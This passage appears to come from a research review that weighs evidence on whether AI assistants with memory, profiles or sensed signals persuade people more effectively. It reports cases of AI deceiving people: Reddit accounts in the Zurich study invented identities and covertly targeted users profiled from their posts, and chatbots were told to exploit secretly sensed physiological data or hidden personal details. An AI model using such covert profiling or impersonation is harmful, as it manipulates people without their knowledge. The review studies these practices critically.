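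Nobody had to pay for anything, so these figures measure interest more than spending. The old personality scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with scores from a new test, so at least this kind of stored information stays accurate for months. The researchers had first tried giving ChatGPT the whole personality profile, but the model of the time couldn't make good use of it. It wrote a sentence for each trait in turn instead of an ad for one person, so they went back to a single trait.

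### Personalized advice on stocks

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, and separated personalization of the assistant's tone from personalization of its arguments' content. They asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, having chosen the companies so that any order was defensible. Participants discussed their ranking with an AI that argued for an order assigned to it in advance, and then they ranked the companies again.

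In every group, the model knew the participant's first ranking, how likely they were to invest in each company, and their reasons. Two kinds of information came on top of that, in a design with four equal groups:

- For style-based personalization, the model received the participant's scores on the Big Five traits and adjusted its tone, the length of its replies and how much it hedged.
- For context-based personalization, it received their age group, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, household income, household status and a summary of their values. Every reply had to connect the argument to at least one fact about the participant's life.

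All groups received the same evidence, with the arguments in the same order and the recommendation assigned in the same way. With context-based personalization, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. Some of the additional changes were not toward the AI's ranking, but on balance participants' rankings moved closer to it. Style-based personalization had no reliable effect.

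Personalization made little difference to participants' ratings, however. Their stated likelihood of investing in the AI's favorite company rose by 17.5 points out of 100 with context-based personalization and by 16.0 points without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three companies may have been so close to begin with that even a small nudge could reverse their order. If so, the result applies mainly to decisions in which people are nearly undecided. People bring many such decisions to AI assistants, such as which of two jobs to take or which laptop to buy.

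Participants rated the personalized AI as no more correct, trustworthy or likeable than the version without the personal facts, so a company that tracked only user satisfaction would have missed the effect. They did report that the personalized AI had influenced them more.

### Profiles inferred from Reddit posts

In all of these studies, people told the researchers about themselves. In a University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, a model had to infer the profile from old posts, which makes it the closest case to persuasion based on someone's history. The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the commenter a symbol called a delta. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments over about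 four months and received 137 deltas.

The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three types of AI reply. The generic AI was given only the post's title and text. The personalized AI was also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as inferred by another language model from their posting history. A third version had extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

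The personalized AI seems to have been only slightly more persuasive than the generic AI. Most coverage instead compared the AI with human commenters, which is less useful here. Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025) gives the personalized AI a success rate of 18% and says that the three versions did three to six times as well as humans. According to a blog post by the headset maker VIVE, the generic version came second and was nearly six times as effective as humans. If six times the human rate is about 18%, the generic AI's rate must have been close to the personalized AI's, though this is a rough inference from secondhand reports. The 18% must also be a share of something other than all comments, because 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is less than 8%.

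Another weakness of the comparison is that the personalized AI may have pretended to resemble the poster more often than the unpersonalized AI did, which could explain any advantage it had. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts invented identities, including a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In VIVE's example of a personalized reply, the AI posed as "a fellow African American woman from Mississippi". An assistant that people know to be an AI could not persuade them this way.

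Neither the posters nor the forum's moderators knew about the experiment, and it caused an outcry when the moderators made it public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the principal investigator had received a warning. The researchers said that an ethics committee had approved their work and that it could help online communities protect themselves against more malicious uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. After Reddit announced formal legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish the results, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The figures come only from an anonymous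 draft and have not been peer reviewed.

Even with complete data, the experiment would provide little evidence about conversation histories. The model that wrote the replies received five guesses drawn from the old posts, but not the posts themselves. It therefore had none of the details that might set a history apart from a short profile, such as the reasons a person gave or the arguments that had persuaded them before.

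### Why some studies found gains and others did not

The table gives only personalization gains, leaving out comparisons with humans and with mismatched messages.

| Study | Information about the participant | Outcome | Personalization gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | First rating, written reasons, up to nine other items | Political opinion | +0.43 pp |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Political opinion | −1.37 pp, not significant |
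| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Agreement after a debate | +48.7% in the odds, not significant |
| Matz and colleagues | One personality trait | Hypothetical spending | +$117 for a trip; no clear gain for sneakers |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics, household income and values | Ranking of stocks | 59.2% changed it, against 35.0% |
| University of Zurich | Five guesses from old posts | Deltas on Reddit | Apparently small; unpublished |

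The studies that measured political opinion conflict less than they appear to. The P value that Hackenburg and Margetts report implies a 95% interval from about −3.6 to +0.8 pp, which includes the larger study's estimate of 0.43 pp. An experiment with several thousand people can't detect a gain that small. The stock experiment is also consistent with these results on its 0 to 100 ratings, where the difference was 1.5 points with a wide margin of error. On rating scales, nobody has shown that a short profile adds more than about a point.

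The gains were clearest for consumer and financial choices, perhaps because the profile information was more relevant to those decisions. A person's income and household affect how much financial risk they can take, and someone who hates planning has a reason to prefer a lazy weekend. A person's age or religion is much less relevant to whether they should support NATO. Any kind of tailoring may also have less effect on political opinions, because people have usually heard the main arguments already.

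The models' instructions differed too. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide the personal facts, while Rahman and colleagues required GPT-5.4 to mention one in every reply. Participants in the stock experiment could see that the advice was about them, which may have led them to give it more thought. An assistant with persistent memory is closer to the stock experiment, since its users often know that it stores facts about them and expect it to use them.

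The topic, model, instructions and outcome all changed from one study to the next, so it isn't possible to say which difference matters most. Applying the stock study's instructions to a political issue would help separate their effects. That experiment would still test one sitting and a profile of a dozen items, unlike the trials of assistants with memory that have run for days or weeks.

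## Why a fuller record could add more than a short profile

No experiment has shown that a short profile adds more than about a point to political persuasion. A long record could still add more, for reasons those experiments couldn't test well. The model in the comparison group also learned about its listeners as it talked to them. Age and party may be poor guides to which argument will work on someone, and the person's history may be a better one. A history can also show passing moods and arguments that have worked before. Each of these points faces an objection, and some of the evidence comes from simulated users, who may not respond as people do.

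### What people reveal during the conversation

A model that starts without a profile of someone still learns about them during the conversation, as in the British experiments. If the nurse in the minimum-wage study writes that a higher minimum wage would make her mother's carer too expensive, the model can respond to that worry with or without a profile. The personalization gain excludes the effect of anything the model learns this way.

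In the invented numbers from that study, the generic model moved opinions by 8 pp and the profile added 0.5 pp. Suppose a fixed text with the same arguments had moved another group's opinions by 6 pp. If no other difference between the conversation and the text mattered, adapting to the person would add 2.5 pp in total, with 2 pp coming from the conversation itself and only 0.5 pp from the profile.

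People tell a model personal stories that it can use in its replies. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants exchanged views with a language model over several turns and rated its replies as most persuasive when they used the participants' own stories. These ratings didn't always match how their opinions changed. One participant called such a reply persuasive but ended up more convinced of their original view.

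*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares profiles given in advance with profiles inferred during the conversation. One language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played a client with a detailed persona while another model tried to change the client's mind. DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored the persuasion on a 9-point scale. Across ten persuader models, having the client's full profile raised this score by an average of 18%. The paper also tests two of the ten with a profile that a small, specially trained model had inferred from the conversation so far, and with the profile of a very different client. The table gives the scores for debates.

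| Profile given to the persuader | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.51 | 4.81 |
| A different client's | 3.67 | 5.17 |
| Inferred from the conversation | 4.04 | 5.70 |
| The client's own | 4.63 | 5.87 |

The inferred profile gave DeepSeek, the stronger persuader, 84% of the benefit of the true profile, and gave Qwen 47%. A third of DeepSeek's improvement appeared even with the wrong profile, so a profile may help partly by prompting the model to take its listener into account. These results suggest that models don't make full use of what people tell them in conversation, and that better models could get much of the benefit of a profile without storing anything.

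The simulation probably exaggerates the value of a profile, because the client's character comes entirely from its persona, and no record could describe a real person so completely. Han and colleagues ran a small check in which five people held 50 conversations with one model. Simulated versions of the same five people produced similar average persuasion scores, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.45.

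One objection is that an uninformed model is the right comparison for many purposes. If a company deleted its stored records, its assistant could still learn about users by talking to them, so the deletion would remove only the personalization gain. If that gain is small, storing knowledge about a person may add little, even if the knowledge itself is useful.

A second objection comes from experiments without a conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write single messages, and the generic ones really used no information about the reader. If conversation had been masking a large benefit from personal facts, the targeted messages should have been more persuasive in this experiment, but the generic ones did at least as well.

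Conversation may also matter less than it seems. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between four interactive comparisons and eight that used a single message. This is weak evidence because the comparisons were few and the analysis measured models against human persuaders, who can also adapt in a conversation.

The problem in Hackenburg and Margetts's study may also have been that GPT-4 had the wrong kind of facts.

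### When better information would help

A simple model shows when better information about a person would make an assistant more persuasive. In the model, the assistant can choose from k messages that work equally well on average. Each person's response to each message differs from the average response by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of s percentage points.

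The assistant predicts the differences from what it knows about the person and sends the message with the highest prediction. The correlation between its predictions and the true differences is r, which runs from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. Without any information, the assistant can only pick a message at random, which gives the average effect. The personalization gain is therefore:

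gain = r × s × e(k)

Here e(k) is the expected value of the largest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For five messages it is 1.163, so the highest of five predictions is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. Because the predictions are imperfect, the true difference for that message is on average only r × 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by s converts this to percentage points.

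The table gives the gain for five messages. The values of r and s are illustrative, not estimates.

| Personal differences (s) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pp | 0.12 pp | 0.35 pp | 0.58 pp |
| 2 pp | 0.47 pp | 1.40 pp | 2.33 pp |

If a short profile gives an r of 0.2 and a long record gives 0.6, the record triples the gain. In the bottom row, the gain rises from 0.47 to 1.40 pp. Richer data help only if people differ in what persuades them, and in the top row even perfect knowledge of the person adds only 0.58 pp.

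This makes it hard to tell what the experiments with short profiles imply about long records. The 0.43 pp gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would fit an s of 2 pp and an r of about 0.2, in which case perfect predictions would increase the gain more than fivefold. It would fit equally well with an s of 0.5 pp and an r of about 0.74, in which case perfect predictions would add little. Choosing from more messages would increase the gain in both cases, but slowly, since going from 5 messages to 100 only roughly doubles e(k), to 2.51.

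Which message works best varies from person to person, and this variation matters here. It is easy to confuse with differences in how persuadable people are. The nurse might be easier to persuade than her brother whatever the message, but knowing that wouldn't help an assistant choose what to say to her. It would help to know that she responds to stories while he responds to statistics.

The model leaves out two things that affect the gain from personal information in opposite ways. First, some messages work better than others on average. If one message works best for nearly everyone, an assistant can send it without knowing anything about the person, and personal information helps only with the exceptions, so the formula overstates the gain. Second, an assistant with a long record can write messages it couldn't write otherwise, such as one about what a higher minimum wage would mean for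 the woman who looks after the nurse's mother. People may differ much more in their responses to such messages than to those on a standard list, so a long record could increase s as well as r.

### Predicting what will change someone's mind

Researchers can test whether a person's history improves predictions of what will change their mind without trying to persuade anyone. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, using r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum from the Zurich experiment. They collected 1,676 posts by people who had written at least 15 earlier posts or comments on Reddit. They then gave a language model each post and a reply to it, and had the model predict whether the reply would change the poster's mind and earn a delta.

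The researchers' method adds a profile drawn from the poster's history, in three steps:

1. A small model reads the new post and writes a question about the poster. For a post on healthcare policy, it might ask whether the person puts individual freedom ahead of collective benefit.
2. Search software uses the question to find relevant items among the person's old posts and comments.
3. Another small model summarizes those items as a short profile for the model that makes the prediction.

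The researchers trained the small models by rewarding questions and profiles that led to more accurate predictions. The table gives F1 and AUC scores for predictions made with and without the profile. F1 is the score used earlier for guesses about age and gender. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

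| Predicting model | F1 without history | F1 with profile | AUC without history | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.38 | – | – |

The headline result, a rise in F1 from 0.33 to 0.47, probably overstates how useful the profile was. F1 can rise just because a model answers yes more or less often, even if it gets no better at telling good comments from bad ones. AUC, which doesn't have this problem, rose by only 0.03 for the same model and fell slightly for GPT-4o mini. The test used 168 posts by 69 people, so some of these changes could be due to chance. GPT-5 gained almost nothing, but Park and colleagues had trained the profiles for GPT-4o mini and expect a larger gain from profiles made for GPT-5.

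The study supports the claim that demographics are poor predictors. When the profile listed only demographic traits that a model had extracted from the same past posts, Llama 70B's AUC was 0.657, compared with 0.654 with no information. Demographics lowered GPT-4o mini's AUC.

A person's history also seemed to contain information that the conversation didn't. For comments partway through an exchange, the researchers gave each of three models the earlier turns, the profile, or both. Adding the profile to the earlier turns raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.09 in all three. This is some of the best evidence that a record could add to what a person reveals while talking, though it again relies on F1.

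A longer history didn't help by itself. When the researchers gave Llama 70B the poster's ten latest items unsummarized, F1 was 0.37. With the latest 500, it fell to 0.26, worse than with no history. Another test used PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, and the task was to predict which reply a person would rate highest. General summaries of a person's whole history again did worse than no information, and even the trained profile raised F1 only from 0.575 to 0.588. PRISM is closer than Reddit to the record an assistant would hold, but liking a reply is different from being persuaded by it.

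It also isn't clear that the method finds the parts of a history that matter. When the trained profiler was given randomly chosen old posts instead of the ones found by search, it still raised Llama 70B's F1 to 0.43, which was about three-quarters of the full improvement. The profiler also reads the new post, so part of the benefit may come from describing the view in that post better. The old posts scored as most useful for predicting the same person's response differed almost completely across the three models. The researchers conclude that each model needs its own selection, but the usefulness scores could instead have been mostly noise.

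Even a much better predictor would not show that an assistant could use its predictions to persuade people. The commenters had not used this method to tailor their comments, and the posters had asked strangers to challenge their views. For Llama 8B, the trained profiles improved predictions on moral and everyday topics but not on political ones, which matches the weak results for personalization in political experiments.

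### Moods and other passing states

A single survey shows how someone is on the day they take it. A record built up over months could show both lasting characteristics, which psychologists call traits, and temporary conditions, which they call states. For example, a nurse may want reassurance after a night shift and statistics on her day off. A persuader who could tell the difference would know when to use each kind of argument.

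Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated how much of what people express reflects a passing state and how much reflects a stable trait. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and had GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the post's author. The questionnaires covered 26 characteristics, including personality, values and attitudes to risk. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72–74% of the variation in scores, and differences between people accounted for the other 26–28%.

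If that is right, a fixed profile misses most of how a person comes across on a given day. But the 72–74% includes measurement error as well as real changes in state, and the error may be large. The researchers scored every post in two ways, and the two scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06. They also caution that with three posts per person, chance inflates the apparent trait share. If their calculation doesn't correct for this, random scores could produce a trait share of about 25%, very close to what they found.

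Some of the variation was real. Both scoring methods found more anxiety and similar feelings in posts from a suicide-support forum than in posts from a general one, and more concern with security in posts about personal finance. But these differences partly reflect the subject of the posts, and an assistant can see the subject of a conversation without a record.

Harry and colleagues also report that language models are "state-blind", because their answers hardly changed when the prompt described an anxious person instead of a confident one. However, the models had to answer as that person, according to the prompts in the paper's appendix. The test therefore measured how well they played a role and does not show whether an assistant would adapt to an anxious user.

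*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about a person's current state makes a chatbot more persuasive. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of these conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after each reply and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

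While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position with sensing, on a 1 to 7 scale. That equals 9.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, about 22 times the gain from short profiles in the large British study. But the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, and small experiments that find an effect often overestimate it.

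The measurements may not have caused the difference, because the chatbot received them and the instructions together. In an earlier test of its replies, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both, 15% when it had only the instructions and 3% when it had only the measurements. With both, it also asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions, which might be more persuasive regardless of the listener's heart rate. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot inferred anyone's emotions correctly.

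Even if states matter a great deal, a persuader would usually learn more about the nurse's current state from her latest message than from a stored record that may be out of date. The record may be most useful as a baseline. Short, flat replies could mean that she is exhausted or that she always writes that way, and only her earlier conversations would show which. They might also show that she tends to agree to things late at night and regret them the next day.

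### Learning from earlier attempts

An assistant could also record which arguments had worked on a person before. Researchers have built a system that does this, but so far they have tried it only on simulated customers. For *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 customer personas and used language models to generate car insurance renewal conversations for each one, with at least one conversation per year from 2015 to 2025. Between conversations, a persona might have an accident, lose a job or have a child.

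MERIT stores four kinds of information about each customer:

- a summary of each past conversation and whether the customer agreed to buy
- estimates of the customer's trust, sensitivity to price and readiness to decide
- a running score for each persuasion strategy, such as logical or emotional appeals
- the discounts that the customer asked for and the offers that worked

MERIT also keeps a library of explanations. For each turn of the earlier conversations, it writes three possible replies, and GPT-5 picks the most persuasive and explains why it would work on this customer. When MERIT talks to the customer again, it looks up the eight most relevant explanations.

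Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the persuasive appeal of replies out of 5. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, scored 4.10 with MERIT, 3.79 with the best ordinary memory method and 3.25 with no memory. GLM-5.1, a stronger model, scored 4.74 with MERIT and 4.68 with a running summary of past conversations, so MERIT's record of what had worked added almost nothing beyond the summary.

Removing any one part of the memory lowered the small model's score to between 2.2 and 2.6, and Kirti and colleagues argue that every part is therefore essential. But the model scored 3.25 with no memory. Losing one of five sources of information shouldn't leave a system worse off than having none, so the removals may have disrupted it in some other way.

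Human annotators also preferred MERIT's replies to those of two other memory systems, but they were judging the text, not being sold insurance themselves. The simulated customers may also be more consistent than real ones. A language model generates the reactions of a cautious, low-income customer, and it may repeat the same stereotype each year. A real customer may respond to an emotional appeal about their car and ignore one about their taxes.

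With a real person, learning from results alone would be slow. Suppose the nurse's assistant uses five kinds of argument, and their true effects on her vary with the standard deviation of 2 pp from the earlier example. Her opinion also moves for other reasons each time, such as the topic or the news that day, with a standard deviation of 15 pp. If the assistant averages the results of n attempts with each kind of argument, the correlation between those averages and the true effects is:

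r = 2 / √(2² + 15²/n)

One attempt with each kind gives an r of 0.13, and ten with each give 0.39. Reaching 0.6 takes about 32 attempts with each, or 160 in total. The assistant would also have to find out after every attempt how far her opinion had moved. These inputs are again illustrative, but a few months of ordinary use would rarely provide that many clear results.

An assistant could learn faster by reading what the nurse says. If she writes that she made up her mind about moving because of her colleague's story, the assistant may learn more from that one sentence than from dozens of ratings, provided the story was the real reason. An assistant could also base its first prediction on what works on similar people and use her own record only to adjust it.

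Repeated attempts at persuasion may change the user as well as the record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that a helpful track record made AI persuaders more successful but had little effect for human ones. An assistant could therefore become more persuasive over several months because the user trusts it more, even if it has learned nothing useful about them.

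## What trials of assistants with memory found over days and weeks

In two randomized trials, one over five days and one over four weeks, some people used an assistant with memory and others used the same assistant equally often without memory. This design separates the effect of memory from that of repeated exposure. In both trials, people's views of the assistant shifted over time, and memory had little effect on most of those views. Neither trial has a published result yet on whether memory makes an assistant better at changing someone's opinion.

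### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, describe a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships on five consecutive days. Each session lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic, such as planning a difficult conversation. Before the first session, everyone filled in a long survey about their personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

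- **Control.** The chatbot started afresh every day.
- **Memory.** The chatbot received a summary of the participant's earlier sessions, which the researchers updated after each day.
- **Survey.** The chatbot received the same summary of the participant's survey answers every day.

In the last two groups, the researchers told the chatbot to work personal details into its replies without mentioning that it had them. On a seven-point scale, participants rated these chatbots as more personalized than the control chatbot, by 0.80 points in the memory group and 0.94 points in the survey group.

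The table shows how much each measure changed from one session to the next in the control group, and how much memory added to that change.

| Measure | Change per session, control group | Extra change per session with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | +0.03, not significant |
| Competence of the chatbot | +0.14 | Not significant |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | +0.14 | +0.04, not significant |
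| Intimacy of the conversation | +0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
| Willingness to act on its advice | +0.08 | +0.02, not significant |
| Number of personal disclosures | +0.16 | +0.10, significant |

Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose in every group. Participants rated closeness by picking one of seven pictures, and the control group's average rose by about 0.6 of a step by the fifth session. Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect of memory.

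Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but the trial had no group that stopped using the chatbot, so other changes over the week could also explain them. For example, the topic changed every day, and planning a difficult conversation may produce more useful advice than discussing what makes a good relationship. The analysis also left out the one in ten participants who dropped out, who may have liked the chatbot least. The comparisons between groups are more reliable because all three groups went through the same week.

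After the last session, the researchers tested whether participants would accept bad suggestions from an AI. They asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and promised 10 cents for each physically possible use, plus $2 if every use on the list was possible. An assistant offered ten possible uses, such as resetting a router, and ten impossible ones, such as extending a wifi signal. Everyone saw the same ready-made suggestions, so memory could affect the result only by changing how participants felt about the assistant.

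On average, the memory group accepted 0.12 more of the impossible suggestions, a difference that could easily be chance. In an exploratory analysis, the memory group also accepted 0.48 more of the possible ones (0.17 standard deviations; P = 0.027). The researchers did not correct this P value for the number of tests. With more than ten exploratory measures and two personalized groups, about one result below 0.05 would be expected even if personalization had no effect.

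If the effect is real, it isn't necessarily harmful, since participants earned money by taking a possible suggestion. The result also doesn't show that memory made people more accepting only of good suggestions. The margins of error for the two kinds of suggestion overlap, so memory may have had the same small effect on both.

After five days of talking to the chatbot, participants in the trial's control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The survey group showed no such drop for friends and experts. This could matter for persuasion because someone who consults fewer people hears fewer objections to what an assistant tells them, but the trial didn't check whether participants asked anyone less often.

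### Less willingness to take advice on the first day

After each session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to act on the chatbot's advice from that day. On the first day, both personalized groups were less willing than the control group, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 points with the survey.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike advice from a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport with it. If so, most of the experiments with short profiles tested personalization when people were most wary of it, because each participant had only one session. A profile might work better on someone who had used the assistant for months.

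However, the memory chatbot had no information about anyone on the first day, because there were no earlier sessions to summarize. Its group was still almost as reluctant as the survey group, whose chatbot had a full profile. Both chatbots had the same instructions on how to personalize, which the control chatbot didn't have, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this may explain the gap between these groups and the control group.

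The instructions could have made the advice worse. They called for very few generic replies, which is hard to achieve without any information about the user. They also called for matching the user's tone and not escalating emotions. The control instructions printed in the paper's appendix don't include the guidance on tone and emotions, so the control chatbot may have given more forceful advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also reports that tailoring replies to the user's context made an assistant less persuasive, but the tailored replies differed in length and readability too.

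The results from the following days don't settle the question. Willingness to take advice rose faster in the survey group than in the control group, as would be expected if people get used to being known. In the memory group it rose at about the same rate as in the control group, and the estimates imply that about three-quarters of the first-day gap remained on day five. By then, people whose chatbot remembered them were about as willing to act on its advice as the control group had been on the first day.

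### Disclosures that feed the record

Memory could also increase an assistant's influence indirectly, by encouraging people to say more about themselves. The assistant would then have more to remember, which might encourage people to say even more.

Akbulut and colleagues found some evidence for the first step. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro count the feelings, opinions, personal experiences and facts that participants disclosed. The count rose over the week in every group, but it rose about 60% faster with memory. The estimates imply that the memory group disclosed about 4% more than the control group on the first day and about 15% more on the fifth. This result was also exploratory, and the difference averaged over all five days was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.052).

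The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences, which would help a persuader more than facts such as age or occupation. Participants in the memory group didn't rate their conversations as more intimate than the control group did, so they may not have noticed they were sharing more. The extra disclosures may also have been fairly trivial. The researchers counted them but did not rate how sensitive they were.

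People can write shorter messages to a chatbot as they get to know it. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed users of PAIR, a companion chatbot that remembers earlier sessions, for 14 days. Their messages got about 4.3% shorter each day, or about 44% over the two weeks, although they used PAIR about as often at the end as at the start and rated it slightly more helpful in the second week (5.14, compared with 4.94 in the first). They may have needed fewer words because PAIR had already stored the background, or they may have learned what to include to get a good reply.

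These results don't show that PAIR's record stopped growing, because a shorter message can still contain something new. But they make it risky to assume that a rise in disclosure over five days would continue for six months. In the much longer histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, ChatGPT users kept disclosing personal information at a nearly constant rate.

### Four weeks with and without chat history

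Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a longer trial with 1,996 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- Memory. For 999 people, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them. For the other 997, it started afresh each time.
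- Topic. Half of the participants discussed their own emotional and personal concerns, and the other half debated UK policy.
- Manner. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user.

Participants could tell whether the model had memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember their previous conversations, they answered 83.6 out of 100 on average with memory and 33.0 without. But memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional and social wellbeing after the month. It most clearly affected what kind of thing they took the model to be, though the model's manner affected this more.

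| Rating, 0 to 100 | Effect of memory | Effect of a warm manner, compared with a cold one |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | Not significant | +7.4 pp |
| Likeable | Not significant | +5.4 pp |
| More like a friend than a tool | +3.0 pp | +14.5 pp |
| Seems conscious | +4.5 pp | +11.0 pp |

A warm manner also made people feel remembered when they weren't. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points higher for remembering them. Kirk and colleagues think this may be why real memory made so little difference. If a company removed stored memories but kept a warm manner, users might therefore keep much of their sense of being known.

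Repeated exposure had more mixed effects than in the DeepMind trial. Participants' sadness that their conversations were over rose by about 1.9 points a week, but their sense that the model understood them fell by about 1.7 points a week. Overall, they found it no more helpful over time. People who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the model more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. So longer use doesn't increase every kind of trust, and its effect on reliance depends on what people use the assistant for.

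The trial used a model from 2024 that was much weaker than today's assistants. The trial's estimates are also too imprecise to rule out small effects of memory. The 95% interval for the friend-or-tool rating extends about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate, so the trial wouldn't have detected an effect as small as the 0.43 pp gain from short profiles in the large British study.

### A stress chatbot with data from a smart ring

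*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot that helps people manage stress. Sixty adults from a university community, in two groups, used it every other day for four weeks. Both groups' chatbots had summaries of earlier conversations, so the study did not compare memory with no memory. One group's chatbot also had data from a ring that tracked sleep, heart rate and activity.

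The software compared each person's latest data with their own average. The chatbot mentioned physical activity in 71.8% of its sessions with the group that had ring data. When the researchers asked about the experience, 44.4% of that group praised the personalization, compared with 14.3% of the group without ring data. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% with ring data and 3.6% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

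The ring data may not have caused these differences. The researchers did not assign people to groups at random, and they recruited the groups with different flyers, one of which advertised the chance to try the ring. The ring group's chatbot also wrote a new opening message for each session, while the other chatbot used a fixed template that could have made it seem less personal. The study suggests that a richer record can make a chatbot feel more tailored, but the researchers didn't test whether people change their minds more.

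### Opinion change after months of use

None of these trials measured how much stored memory helps an assistant move people toward a position chosen by someone else after months of ordinary use. The longest trial lasted four weeks. Participants spent less than two hours talking to the chatbot in the DeepMind trial and about two to three hours in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Someone who uses an assistant for work and personal problems could spend more time than that with it in a week.

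The researchers also decided when people would talk and chose most of the topics. The resulting records lacked much of what might make a long history useful, such as a decision the user came back to over several months. In the DeepMind trial, the chatbot's task was to help participants explore a topic, and it was not instructed to change their minds.

The results on closeness and likeability don't rule out an effect of memory on persuasion. In Rahman and colleagues' stock experiment, the personalized AI changed more rankings without seeming more trustworthy or likeable.

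Kirk and colleagues have collected data that could show whether memory changes how much a model influences people. About half of the participants talked to a model with memory. In the political conversations, the model argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. Each week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers are leaving these results to a separate paper. The results may still reveal little about what happens when an assistant keeps returning to the same issue, because participants chose from a menu of 25 political topics.

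### Whether small effects could add up

A small effect could matter more if it built up over many conversations. Suppose the nurse's assistant argues for a higher minimum wage again and again. Each contact adds *e* percentage points to her agreement, and a share *q* of the effect survives until the next contact. The effect is *e* after one contact, *e* + *qe* after two, and *e* + *qe* + *q*²*e* after three. After *n* contacts, it is:

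total = e × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

Since *q* is less than 1, *qⁿ* shrinks toward zero as the contacts continue, and the total approaches *e* / (1 − *q*).

We can set *e* to 0.43 pp, the personalization gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. About 40% of the persuasion effect in their study remained after a month, so *q* is 0.4 for monthly contacts, assuming the gain fades at the same rate. The total gain is then 0.43 pp after the first contact, 0.60 after the second and 0.67 after the third. It levels off at 0.72 pp, so even years of monthly contacts would produce a gain only about two-thirds larger than that of a single conversation.

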